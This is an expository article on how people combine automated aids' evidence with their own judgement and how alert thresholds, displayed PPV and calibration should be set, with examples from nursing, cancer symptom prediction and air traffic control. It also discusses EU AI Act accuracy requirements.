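Alignment ensures that a good monotone policy exists, but users still have to find it. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses how quickly someone could find one from experience. It measures this by regret, the total utility a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start.

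Without alignment, a learner may have to find the best action separately for every combination of their own confidence and the aid's. Four levels of user confidence and ten displayed figures give 40 combinations. Corvelo Benz and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, regret over T decisions grows at least in proportion to √(|H| × |B| × T), where |H| is the number of user levels and |B| the number of figures the aid can display.

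Under perfect alignment, the best policy has one cutoff on the aid's displayed confidence for each level of user confidence, so with four user levels the learner needs to find only four cutoffs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues gave a method whose regret grows no faster than √(|H| × T × log T), where |H| is the number of user levels and T is the number of decisions. This bound does not depend on how many confidence values the aid can display. When |H| is small compared with T, they could remove |H| from the bound too.

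They tested the method on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. In all four card groups and three of the four tasks, it had lower regret than a method that learned every combination separately. It did well even in the worst-aligned card group, because it requires only that events become more common as the aid's figure rises within each level of user confidence. It didn't have lower regret on the income task, where this condition often failed. The condition also fails on the hypothetical ward, where a worried nurse would need to act when the display is below some cutoff instead of above it.

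The learners in these tests were algorithms, so the results don't show that people would learn faster with an aligned aid. The analysis also assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision, but a screener who clears a bag may never find out what was inside.

### How far people fall short of the best combination

Bartlett and McCarley measured how well people combine an aid's evidence with their own, using a task simple enough that the best possible result was known. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. They knew that the simulated aid was right 93% of the time (d′ = 3). In the first and third experiments (40 and 36 participants), the aid gave a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second (37 participants), it gave only the colour.

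If two judges make independent errors and both report the strength of their evidence, the best method is to give more weight to the more accurate judge. The d′ of the pair is then:

best d′ = √(d′ of user² + d′ of aid²)

Participants working alone had an average hit rate of about 82% and a false alarm rate of about 14%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2. The best combination of their judgement and the aid's would therefore have had a d′ of about 3.6, but their actual d′ with the aid was about 2.5.

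This means that participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. The aid alone was right 93% of the time, and the best combination would have been right about 96% of the time. Participants using the aid would have done better if they had copied its answers without looking at the images.

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven possible strategies. The table shows how far each strategy's predicted d′ was above or below the d′ participants achieved, as a range over the three experiments.

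| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Average the evidence, weighted by accuracy | 0.97 to 1.06 |
| Average the evidence with equal weights | 0.88 to 0.97 |
| Adjust one's own cutoff by the ideal amount after each answer from the aid | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Answer "orange" if either the user or the aid does | 0.40 to 0.52 |
| Always follow the more accurate of the two | 0.24 to 0.37 |
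| Follow the aid on a random 93% of images | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Toss a coin when the two disagree | −0.31 to −0.23 |

Participants' d′ was closest to that predicted by a form of probability matching, in which people follow the aid on a random share of trials equal to its accuracy. But participants probably weren't doing this, because the aid's answers influenced their own much less than the strategy predicts. They seem to have given the aid too little weight in some other way that happened to produce a similar d′.

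Overconfidence is one possible cause, though the experiments didn't test it. Suppose a user is right 84% of the time and the aid 93%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the aid is right about 72% of the time, so the user should switch unless the evidence for their own answer is unusually strong. A user who believes they are right 95% of the time will keep their own answer. Better-calibrated self-confidence might therefore help people use an accurate aid, but simple feedback may not be enough to improve calibration. Bartlett and McCarley's participants learned after every image whether their answer was right, and still fell well short of the best combination.

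People seem to combine evidence better with each other than with an automated aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference abstract about an aid that also had a d′ of 3, reports that people working with the aid were much less efficient than pairs of people.

### Better aids and different displays

The shortfall depends on the aid's accuracy. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the two more accurate aids improved participants' discrimination. But compared with the best possible combination of their own judgement and the aid's, participants did nearly as well as they could with the 60% aid and fell further short with the other two.

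The formula for the best d′ helps explain this. A user who is right 84% of the time alone could reach at most about 85% with the 60% aid, 93% with the 85% aid and 98% with the 96% aid. A user who ignored the aid would fall short of that maximum by about 1 percentage point with the 60% aid and 14 points with the 96% aid, so the same habit of discounting advice does much more harm when the aid is good.

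In the 2017 experiments, showing the aid's confidence as a number made no detectable difference. The gain in d′ in the first two experiments was 0.48 with the numbers and 0.55 without them. Participants knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, so they may not have known how much more weight to give 2.14 than 1.07.

In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley tested whether other formats would help people combine the aid's evidence with their own. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) lists the formats as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, and verbal descriptions with or without a spatial display. The aid improved discrimination, but with every format participants performed far below the level they could have reached by combining the evidence in the best way.

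These results are compatible with the experiments in which graded alerts helped people who had other tasks to do or couldn't check the alerts. Bartlett and McCarley's participants looked at every image and had no other work, so the grading could help them only if they combined it with what they saw.

### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

If people give an accurate aid too little weight, a designer could compensate by overstating its confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who found that people in some settings made better decisions with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones.

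In a simple model, a display could compensate for users who give the aid too little weight by overstating its confidence. Suppose events and non-events are equally common, and users should add the logarithm of the aid's odds to the logarithm of their own. If they give the aid only half the weight it deserves, the designer can double the logarithm of its odds, which squares the odds. A true 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes 16 to 1, which the display shows as 94%. A user who gives this half its proper weight then treats it as 4 to 1, the correct value.

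The obvious objection to deliberately inflating the displayed confidence is that it misleads users who take the figure literally. When the aid displays 94%, it is right only 80% of the time, so these users will trust it too much, just as they would if the overconfidence were accidental.

The benefit of exaggerating the aid's figures also depends on how much users discount the aid, which varies between people and aids. Someone who already gives the aid full weight will over-trust it once its figures are exaggerated. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiment, people discounted the 60% aid by nearly the ideal amount, so exaggeration had almost nothing to correct.

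If users notice that answers displayed at 94% are right only 80% of the time, they may discount the aid more heavily, and the designer would have to exaggerate further to get the same effect. They may even stop trusting the aid altogether, as participants in the earlier experiment did when they learned that its confidence figures were wrong.

Exaggerating the figures would not solve the problem on the hypothetical ward either. It would raise the 20% and might lower the 10%, but the order would stay the same, and the worried nurse needs it reversed. Calibrating the figures separately for each level of user confidence changes the order where necessary and keeps every figure accurate.

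## Setting the threshold and the display together

People use an aid's stated accuracy to decide which alerts are worth their time. Moving the threshold changes that accuracy, and users may respond in a way that undoes the benefit of moving it.

### A lower threshold that finds fewer events

Suppose a nurse checks an alert only if its stated chance of being right is at least 20%. The hospital uses the example aid, with a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 5%, and displays the same PPV for every alert. With the threshold at 1, the display shows 22%, so the nurse checks every alert and finds 421 of the 500 events in 10,000 cases.

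The hospital then lowers the threshold to 0.5 to catch more events. The aid now gives 3,398 alerts and catches 467 events, so only 14% of its alerts are right. If the display shows 14%, the nurse stops checking alerts and finds none of the 467 events. If the hospital leaves the old 22% in place, the nurse finds them all, but only because the display overstates how often the alerts are right. If 22% of the alerts were right, they would include about 750 events.

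A truthful alternative is to split the alerts into two levels. Alarms, with scores above 1, are right 22% of the time, and warnings, with scores between 0.5 and 1, are right 3% of the time. The hospital could also display a calibrated probability for each case.

| Threshold and display | Stated chance of being right | Alerts the nurse checks | Events found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one level | 22% | 1,928 | 421 |
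| 0.5, one level, new figure | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, one level, old figure | 22% (false) | 3,398 | 467 |
| 0.5, two levels | 22% and 3% | 1,928 | 421 |
| 0.5, figure for each case | 2% to nearly 100% | About 650 | About 294 |

With the two-level display, the nurse starts checking again but finds no more events than with the original threshold, because the 46 extra events are all among the warnings, which the nurse ignores. Lowering the threshold helps only if somebody, such as a colleague with more time, acts on the warnings, or if a warning triggers something that takes little effort, such as a repeat measurement.

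The 22% label was an average that included many weak alerts. When each case has its own figure, a nurse who checks only above 20% skips those weak alerts and finds fewer events. Whether this is worse depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Checking only above 20% amounts to treating a miss as four times as bad. With that weighting, the weighted total of errors falls from 1,823 with the 22% label to about 1,180 with individual figures. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the total rises from about 3,010 to 4,280.

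### What the result depends on

The example assumes that the nurse believes the displayed figure, has no other evidence and applies a strict cutoff. If nurses' cutoffs were spread evenly between 10% and 30%, use would fall less abruptly. About 60% of nurses would check alerts labelled 22%, and 20% would check alerts labelled 14%. On average, they would find about 253 events at the higher threshold and 93 at the lower one, so lowering the threshold would still do harm.

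A nurse's own observations would reduce the effect further. If a patient's appearance triples the odds of deterioration, an alert labelled 14% has a 33% chance of being right, and the nurse would check it. The lower threshold would then lead to checks only on patients who already looked unwell.

The example also requires the nurse and the designer to disagree about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they agreed, and the designer set the threshold at their shared cutoff on a calibrated score, PPV could not fall below that cutoff and the nurse would check every alert. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if a miss is about 52 times as bad as a false alarm, but the nurse behaves as if it were four times as bad. The designer should find out why before changing the display. The nurse may underestimate the harm of a missed deterioration, or the designer may not realise how much other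 work each check displaces.

If nobody can resolve the disagreement, the designer can still lower the threshold slightly. It can go down to about 0.91 before a single truthful label falls below 20%. At 0.91, the aid alerts for 431 events, ten more than at a threshold of 1.

### A threshold that depends on likelihood

One system in American air traffic control links the timing of an alert to its likelihood. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, describe the Conflict Probe, which warns controllers that two aircraft may come too close. If a conflict is certain, the alert appears 20 minutes ahead. If it is less than certain, the alert comes later, on a linear scale that reaches 10 minutes for a probability of zero. With p for the probability, the rule is:

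warning time = 10 + 10p minutes

A conflict with a probability of 50% therefore triggers an alert 15 minutes ahead. The required probability falls as the conflict gets closer, which leaves time for uncertain predictions to become clearer before an alert interrupts anyone.

A controller who knew the rule could estimate the likelihood from when an alert first appeared, if the probability was calibrated and had not changed much since. If engineers changed the scale, the same timing would imply a different likelihood, so training that taught controllers to read the timing this way would have to change with the software.

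### A procedure for designers

The designer has to choose the threshold and the display before the aid goes into use, and revisit both whenever something changes. The steps below start with the decisions that limit the others.

1. State the costs of each error and how many alerts users can check. With misses 19 times as bad as false alarms, the example aid's best threshold of 1 produces 1,928 alerts per 10,000 cases. If staff can check only 1,000, the threshold has to rise to about 1.5. PPV is then 35%, and the aid stays silent for cases with up to a 12% chance of being events, although any case above 5% would be worth checking. Counting those cases shows what the hospital would gain from more staff.

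2. Estimate the base rate in the place where the aid will run, using the same definitions of a case and an event as the aid does. A figure from the developer's test data may describe a different population.

3. Check calibration near each cutoff under consideration, not just over the whole scale.

4. Test several combinations of threshold and display with the people who will use them. Measure how many events they find, how many checks they make and how well they do their other work.

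5. State the PPV and NPV for the chosen threshold, together with the base rate and the period over which an alert counts as right. For graded alerts, give the PPV of each level.

6. Recalculate these figures after any change to the threshold, the software, the sensors or the mix of cases. Users are unlikely to notice a small decline by themselves.

Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin offer a developed method for involving users, though it covers only part of the fourth step. At least three controllers rate an alert from 0 to 5 on 15 properties, such as how noticeable it is and whether they can suppress it. They discuss the most relevant properties in a structured interview. Engineers then build a prototype, the controllers rate it, and the cycle repeats until the result is satisfactory. The method also produces a written record of the reasons for each choice, which would help anyone revising the threshold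 later.

Ratings can't replace a test of behaviour, however. In the drone experiment by Du and colleagues, trust ratings did not differ significantly between displays that led to very different amounts of checking. A nurse might rate an accurate 14% label as clear and useful, then ignore every alert with that label.

### Nausea alarms for cancer patients

The developers of a recent medical system took the first step by starting from workload. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (Yuan, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) describes how they used hospital records to predict, before each cancer treatment, whether any of nine symptoms would get worse in the next 30 days. A symptom counted as worse if the patient's own rating of it rose by three or more points on a 10-point scale. The oncologists on the team thought alarms before 10% of treatments would identify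 high-risk patients without overwhelming staff.

For nausea, a 10% alarm rate meant a risk threshold of 22.9%. Alarms at that threshold had a PPV of 28.5%, against a base rate of 9.2%, and the hit rate was 34.5%. These figures imply the following results for every 1,000 treatments:

| | Nausea got worse | It did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 | 80 | About 111 |
| No alarm | 60 | 828 | About 889 |

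The PPV of 28.5% is higher than the threshold of 22.9%, as it should be for a calibrated score. A clinic could truthfully state either that every alarm means a risk of at least 22.9% or that alarms are right 28.5% of the time on average. The NPV is about 93%, but the absence of an alarm is only mildly reassuring, since nausea does not worsen after 91% of all treatments anyway.

The 22.9% threshold also implies an unstated judgement about how bad each kind of error is. It is the best cutoff if missing a case of worsening nausea is about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The oncologists may consider that ratio reasonable, but a workload target isn't evidence that it is. If preventive medicine is cheap and has few side effects, a missed case may be much worse relative to a false alarm, in which case the clinic should alert more often.

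### One alarm budget for nine symptoms

Monitoring several symptoms increases the workload. When each symptom had its own 10% alarm rate, at least one alarm preceded 35.7% of treatments. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared two ways of reducing that figure to 10%.

| Rule | Risk threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% alarm rate for each symptom | Different for each symptom, 22.9% for nausea | Alarms before 35.7% of treatments |
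| Equal shares of a 10% total, 1.11% for each symptom | Different for each symptom | Higher PPV, lower hit rate |
| One threshold for all symptoms, 10% in total | 41% | Higher PPV for seven symptoms, no alarms for nausea or anxiety |

Equal shares give every symptom some alarms, but very few. Nausea gets worse after 9.2% of treatments, so an aid that gives nausea alarms before only 1.11% of treatments could detect at most 12% of these cases, even if every alarm were right. Equal shares also ignore differences in risk. The last alarm allowed for a common symptom may concern a patient at much higher risk than the last one allowed for a rare symptom.

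Using the same threshold for all nine symptoms avoids this by assigning the available alarms to the predictions with the highest risk. If the scores are calibrated, this finds as many deteriorations as possible for a given number of alarms. It is the right rule if missing any of the symptoms is equally harmful and all false alarms are equally bad. With a threshold of 41%, a miss counts as only about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

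The equal-harm assumption is hard to defend here. When each symptom had its own 10% alarm rate, the odds of an emergency department visit within 30 days were 2.66 times as high after an anxiety alarm as without one. The odds were about 1.85 times as high after an alarm for dyspnoea (breathlessness) or depression, and alarms for the other six symptoms had no significant association with visits. The common threshold therefore silenced the anxiety alarms, which had the strongest link to emergency visits. That link is a reason to examine anxiety separately before turning its alarms off, though it doesn't show that treating anxiety would prevent the visits. Yuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the more important symptoms.

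The common threshold may not suit depression either. Yuan and colleagues compared using the aid with intervening for every patient or for none. For depression, the aid was better than both only at thresholds between 23% and 30%. For fatigue, the range was 7% to 42%, so a threshold of 41% was just inside it.

The choice of rule also determines what the display can show. With a common threshold, it can state "risk at least 41%" for every alarm, whereas with equal shares it needs a separate figure for each symptom. But with the common threshold, the aid never gives a nausea alarm, so a nurse can't infer anything from the absence of one. The display should mark nausea and anxiety as not covered, so that nobody takes the lack of an alarm as reassurance.

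Even accurate figures from Toronto might not hold elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues tested the system at 82 other cancer centres in Ontario, and average discrimination was about as good as before. But the AUC for loss of appetite ranged from 0.32 to 0.77 between centres, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Small numbers of patients may explain some of the lowest values, though for six of the nine symptoms the centres differed by more than chance alone would produce. They recommend monitoring the system at each centre and adjusting it where necessary.

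### How many alerts a stated PPV needs

To verify a stated PPV, the designer needs a sample of alerts whose outcomes are known. With p for the PPV and m for the acceptable margin of error, the usual formula for 95% confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a PPV of 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 96 alerts.

| PPV | Alerts needed for a margin of 10 points | Alerts needed for a margin of 5 points |
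|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | 384 |
| 22% | 66 | 264 |
| 14% | 46 | 185 |

A designer can detect a badly wrong label with a margin of error of 10 points, but needs a smaller margin to predict what the nurse with the 20% cutoff will do. To be confident that a measured PPV of 22% is above 20%, the designer would need a margin of two points, which takes about 1,650 alerts.

Collecting the alerts takes longer at a higher threshold. The example aid produces 96 alerts in about 500 cases at a threshold of 1, but needs about 2,060 cases to produce as many at a threshold of 2. A new aid with a high threshold may therefore run for months before anyone can verify its label. Until then, the display could show a range instead of a single figure.

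Estimating NPV takes larger samples because its useful range is narrow. At a threshold of 1, the example aid's NPV is 99.0%, and estimating it to within half a percentage point would take the outcomes of about 1,500 silent cases.

The formula treats every alert as independent. If each patient sets off four alerts during one illness, and the four are either all right or all wrong, 96 alerts provide no more information than 24 independent ones. When alerts cluster like this, the designer should count patients or episodes instead of alerts.

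Real data may also depart from the bell-curve model, as a study of wireless sensors on surgical wards shows. van Rossum, Bekhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, simulated alarms from hourly scores for 46 patients, 14 of whom had complications. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 cut the number of alarms from 2 to 1.2 per patient per day and the hit rate from 80% to 67%. The share of alarms that were false fell only from 85% to 83%.

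The label "About one alarm in six is right" would have been fair at either threshold, so the designer could have moved the threshold without rewriting the display. But the percentages suggest that there were only 15 complications and that the higher threshold missed two more of them than the lower one. A larger study might find a clearer change in PPV.

### When an alert counts as right

A PPV also depends on how soon the event has to follow the alarm. Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues (2021), in *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices*, studied an early warning score in 3,410 intensive care patients, 283 of whom had a "code blue" emergency such as cardiac arrest. They counted an alarm as true only if it came within a set period before the emergency, called the prediction horizon. Alarms that came too early to act on, such as a week ahead, or too late, such as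 a few seconds ahead, counted as false.

They report that using a 12-hour horizon improved precision (PPV) by about 155%, while the hit rate fell by about 10%. The designer should therefore include the period in the label, as in "22% of alerts are followed by deterioration within 12 hours". Otherwise, a hospital could improve the stated figure by changing the period without changing the alerts.

How often the aid calculates its score also affects how many alarms it raises. Gadhoumi and colleagues found that using the worst measurements in each two-hour period reduced false alarms from 0.19 to 0.08 an hour, with a similar hit rate of about 80%. In the surgical ward study, calculating the score every minute instead of every hour produced up to 70 alarms per patient per day. A software update that changes the interval can therefore make a label false even if the threshold stays the same.

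### Outcomes that nobody observes

Hospitals and airports usually follow up alerts more thoroughly than cases without an alert. If a bag triggers no alert and the screener clears it, nobody opens it later to check whether the aid was right. Staff can estimate PPV from these records, but not NPV or the hit rate. In the extreme case, staff learn only about the events they find by checking alerts. The example aid at a threshold of 1 would then appear to have detected all 421 known events, a hit rate of 100%, when its true hit rate was 84%.

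The remedy is to check some silent cases as well. American air traffic control does this when a facility creates an area where conflict alerts stay off. According to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, reviewers examine 20% of the aircraft pairs that would have triggered an alert there. If they find that an alert would have been appropriate, the facility removes the area.

This check is much more likely to find a common problem than a rare one. If the reviewers chose pairs at random and ten of the suppressed alerts had been appropriate, they would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only one had been appropriate, the chance would be 20%.

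A designer can make such checks more efficient by concentrating on cases just below the threshold. For the example aid, cases scoring between 0.5 and 1 make up 18% of silent cases but include 46 of the 79 missed events. Reviewing 1,000 cases from this range would find about 31 events, compared with 10 in a random sample of 1,000 silent cases. To estimate NPV, the designer also needs some cases with lower scores, and must weight each group by its share of all silent cases.

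### Alerts that prevent their own confirmation

When people act on an alert, they may prevent the event that would have proved it correct. Suppose 22 of every 100 alerts concern patients who would deteriorate without treatment, and nurses prevent half of these deteriorations. The hospital then records 11 deteriorations per 100 alerts. An analyst using only these records would calculate a positive predictive value of 11%, although 22% of the alerts were correct.

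Correcting the display to 11% would make matters worse. A nurse with a cutoff of 20% would stop checking alerts, the preventable deteriorations would return, and the recorded PPV would rise back to 22%. The analyst would then restore the old figure, the nurse would start checking again, and the cycle would repeat.

Showing alerts to doctors can also make the alerts seem more accurate than they are. Van Rossum and colleagues dated each complication from the start of its treatment, because nobody could tell exactly when the complication began. If doctors had seen the alarms, an alarm that prompted early treatment might have counted as a correct prediction, even if the patient would have recovered anyway. To prevent this, the researchers hid the sensor readings from both staff and patients.

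A silent trial of this kind, in which the aid runs but nobody sees its alerts, gives the clearest estimate of PPV and NPV before an aid goes into use. Yuan and colleagues recommend one for their system, which they had tested only on past records. The trial would also let them collect outcomes more completely. About 24% of treatments with a symptom report beforehand had none afterwards. If the same share of nausea alarms lacked an outcome, the true PPV could be from 22% to 46%, depending on what happened to those patients. Yuan and colleagues found no major differences between patients who did and did not report symptoms, so the extremes are unlikely.

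A silent trial can't continue once staff depend on the alerts, and withholding warnings about seriously ill patients may be unethical even for a short time. After the trial, the hospital can ask whoever checks an alert to record what they find before any treatment begins. This works well when the check shows whether the alert was correct, as when a screener opens a bag. It works less well for a prediction about the next 30 days, because the nurse can record the patient's condition but not what would have happened without treatment.

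### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to declare the systems' levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). The instructions must also describe any foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and, where applicable, help users interpret the output (European Commission, *Article 13*).

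Neither article mentions an alert threshold, a base rate or PPV. The maker of the baggage aid could declare its 91% overall accuracy, or perhaps an AUC, and appear to meet the literal duty to give a level and a metric. A screener would not learn from either figure that 40% of the red frames were false alarms.

Other parts of Article 13 support a stricter reading. A threshold that the hospital can move and a base rate that differs from the test data are both foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy. The instructions must also be "complete, correct and clear", which is hard to reconcile with a figure that most users will misunderstand. Article 13 also covers changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned in advance, so a provider that intends to lower the threshold later should have to describe the effect. These arguments rest on what the text implies, and a regulator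 or court might not accept them.

CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, identifies open questions about how to apply both articles. It describes the law's broad scope as a central difficulty, because the same provisions cover very different technologies and uses. Technical standards could address this by requiring systems that give alerts to report PPV and NPV at the threshold in use.

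Providers have more time to prepare than the original law gave them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing those standards. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the law, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The National Law Review gives law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second. A hospital monitor that counts as a high-risk medical device would fall under the later date.

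Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs bias its future inputs. For example, an aid retrained on hospital records could learn to classify patients saved by its alerts as low-risk, and stop alerting for similar patients.

### What American aviation guidance recommends

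The *Signal Design Handbook* is guidance for designers of air traffic control alerts, not a regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded it, but its disclaimer attributes the views to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin alone. They suggest that an alert could show how likely the predicted hazard is, and they want controllers to understand the thresholds designers have set. They don't ask designers to state the PPV at those thresholds.

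Their use of "reliable" could also confuse a designer. They define a signal as reliable if it performs consistently over time, and note that air traffic systems always give an alert when the score crosses the threshold. But their interview guide describes a reliable alarm as one that "always indicates the presence of a hazard", which would mean a PPV of 100%.

They treat accuracy more carefully, giving the example of a smoke detector that is 99.9% accurate over 1,000 days but misses the only fire.

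The handbook also cites a 2008 estimate of how many alerts required no action from the controller:

| Alert | Aircraft en route | Aircraft near airports |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between two aircraft | 62% | 44% |
| Aircraft too low | 91% | 61% |

Many of these alerts were technically correct because the aircraft had crossed the threshold, but the controller may already have been dealing with the problem, or the pilot may have been about to level off. The PPV of such alerts is close to 100% if crossing the threshold is enough to make an alert correct, but the PPV of low-altitude alerts en route is 9% if the controller must also have needed to act. A rule that tied stated accuracy to a threshold would also have to specify which definition of a correct alert to use.
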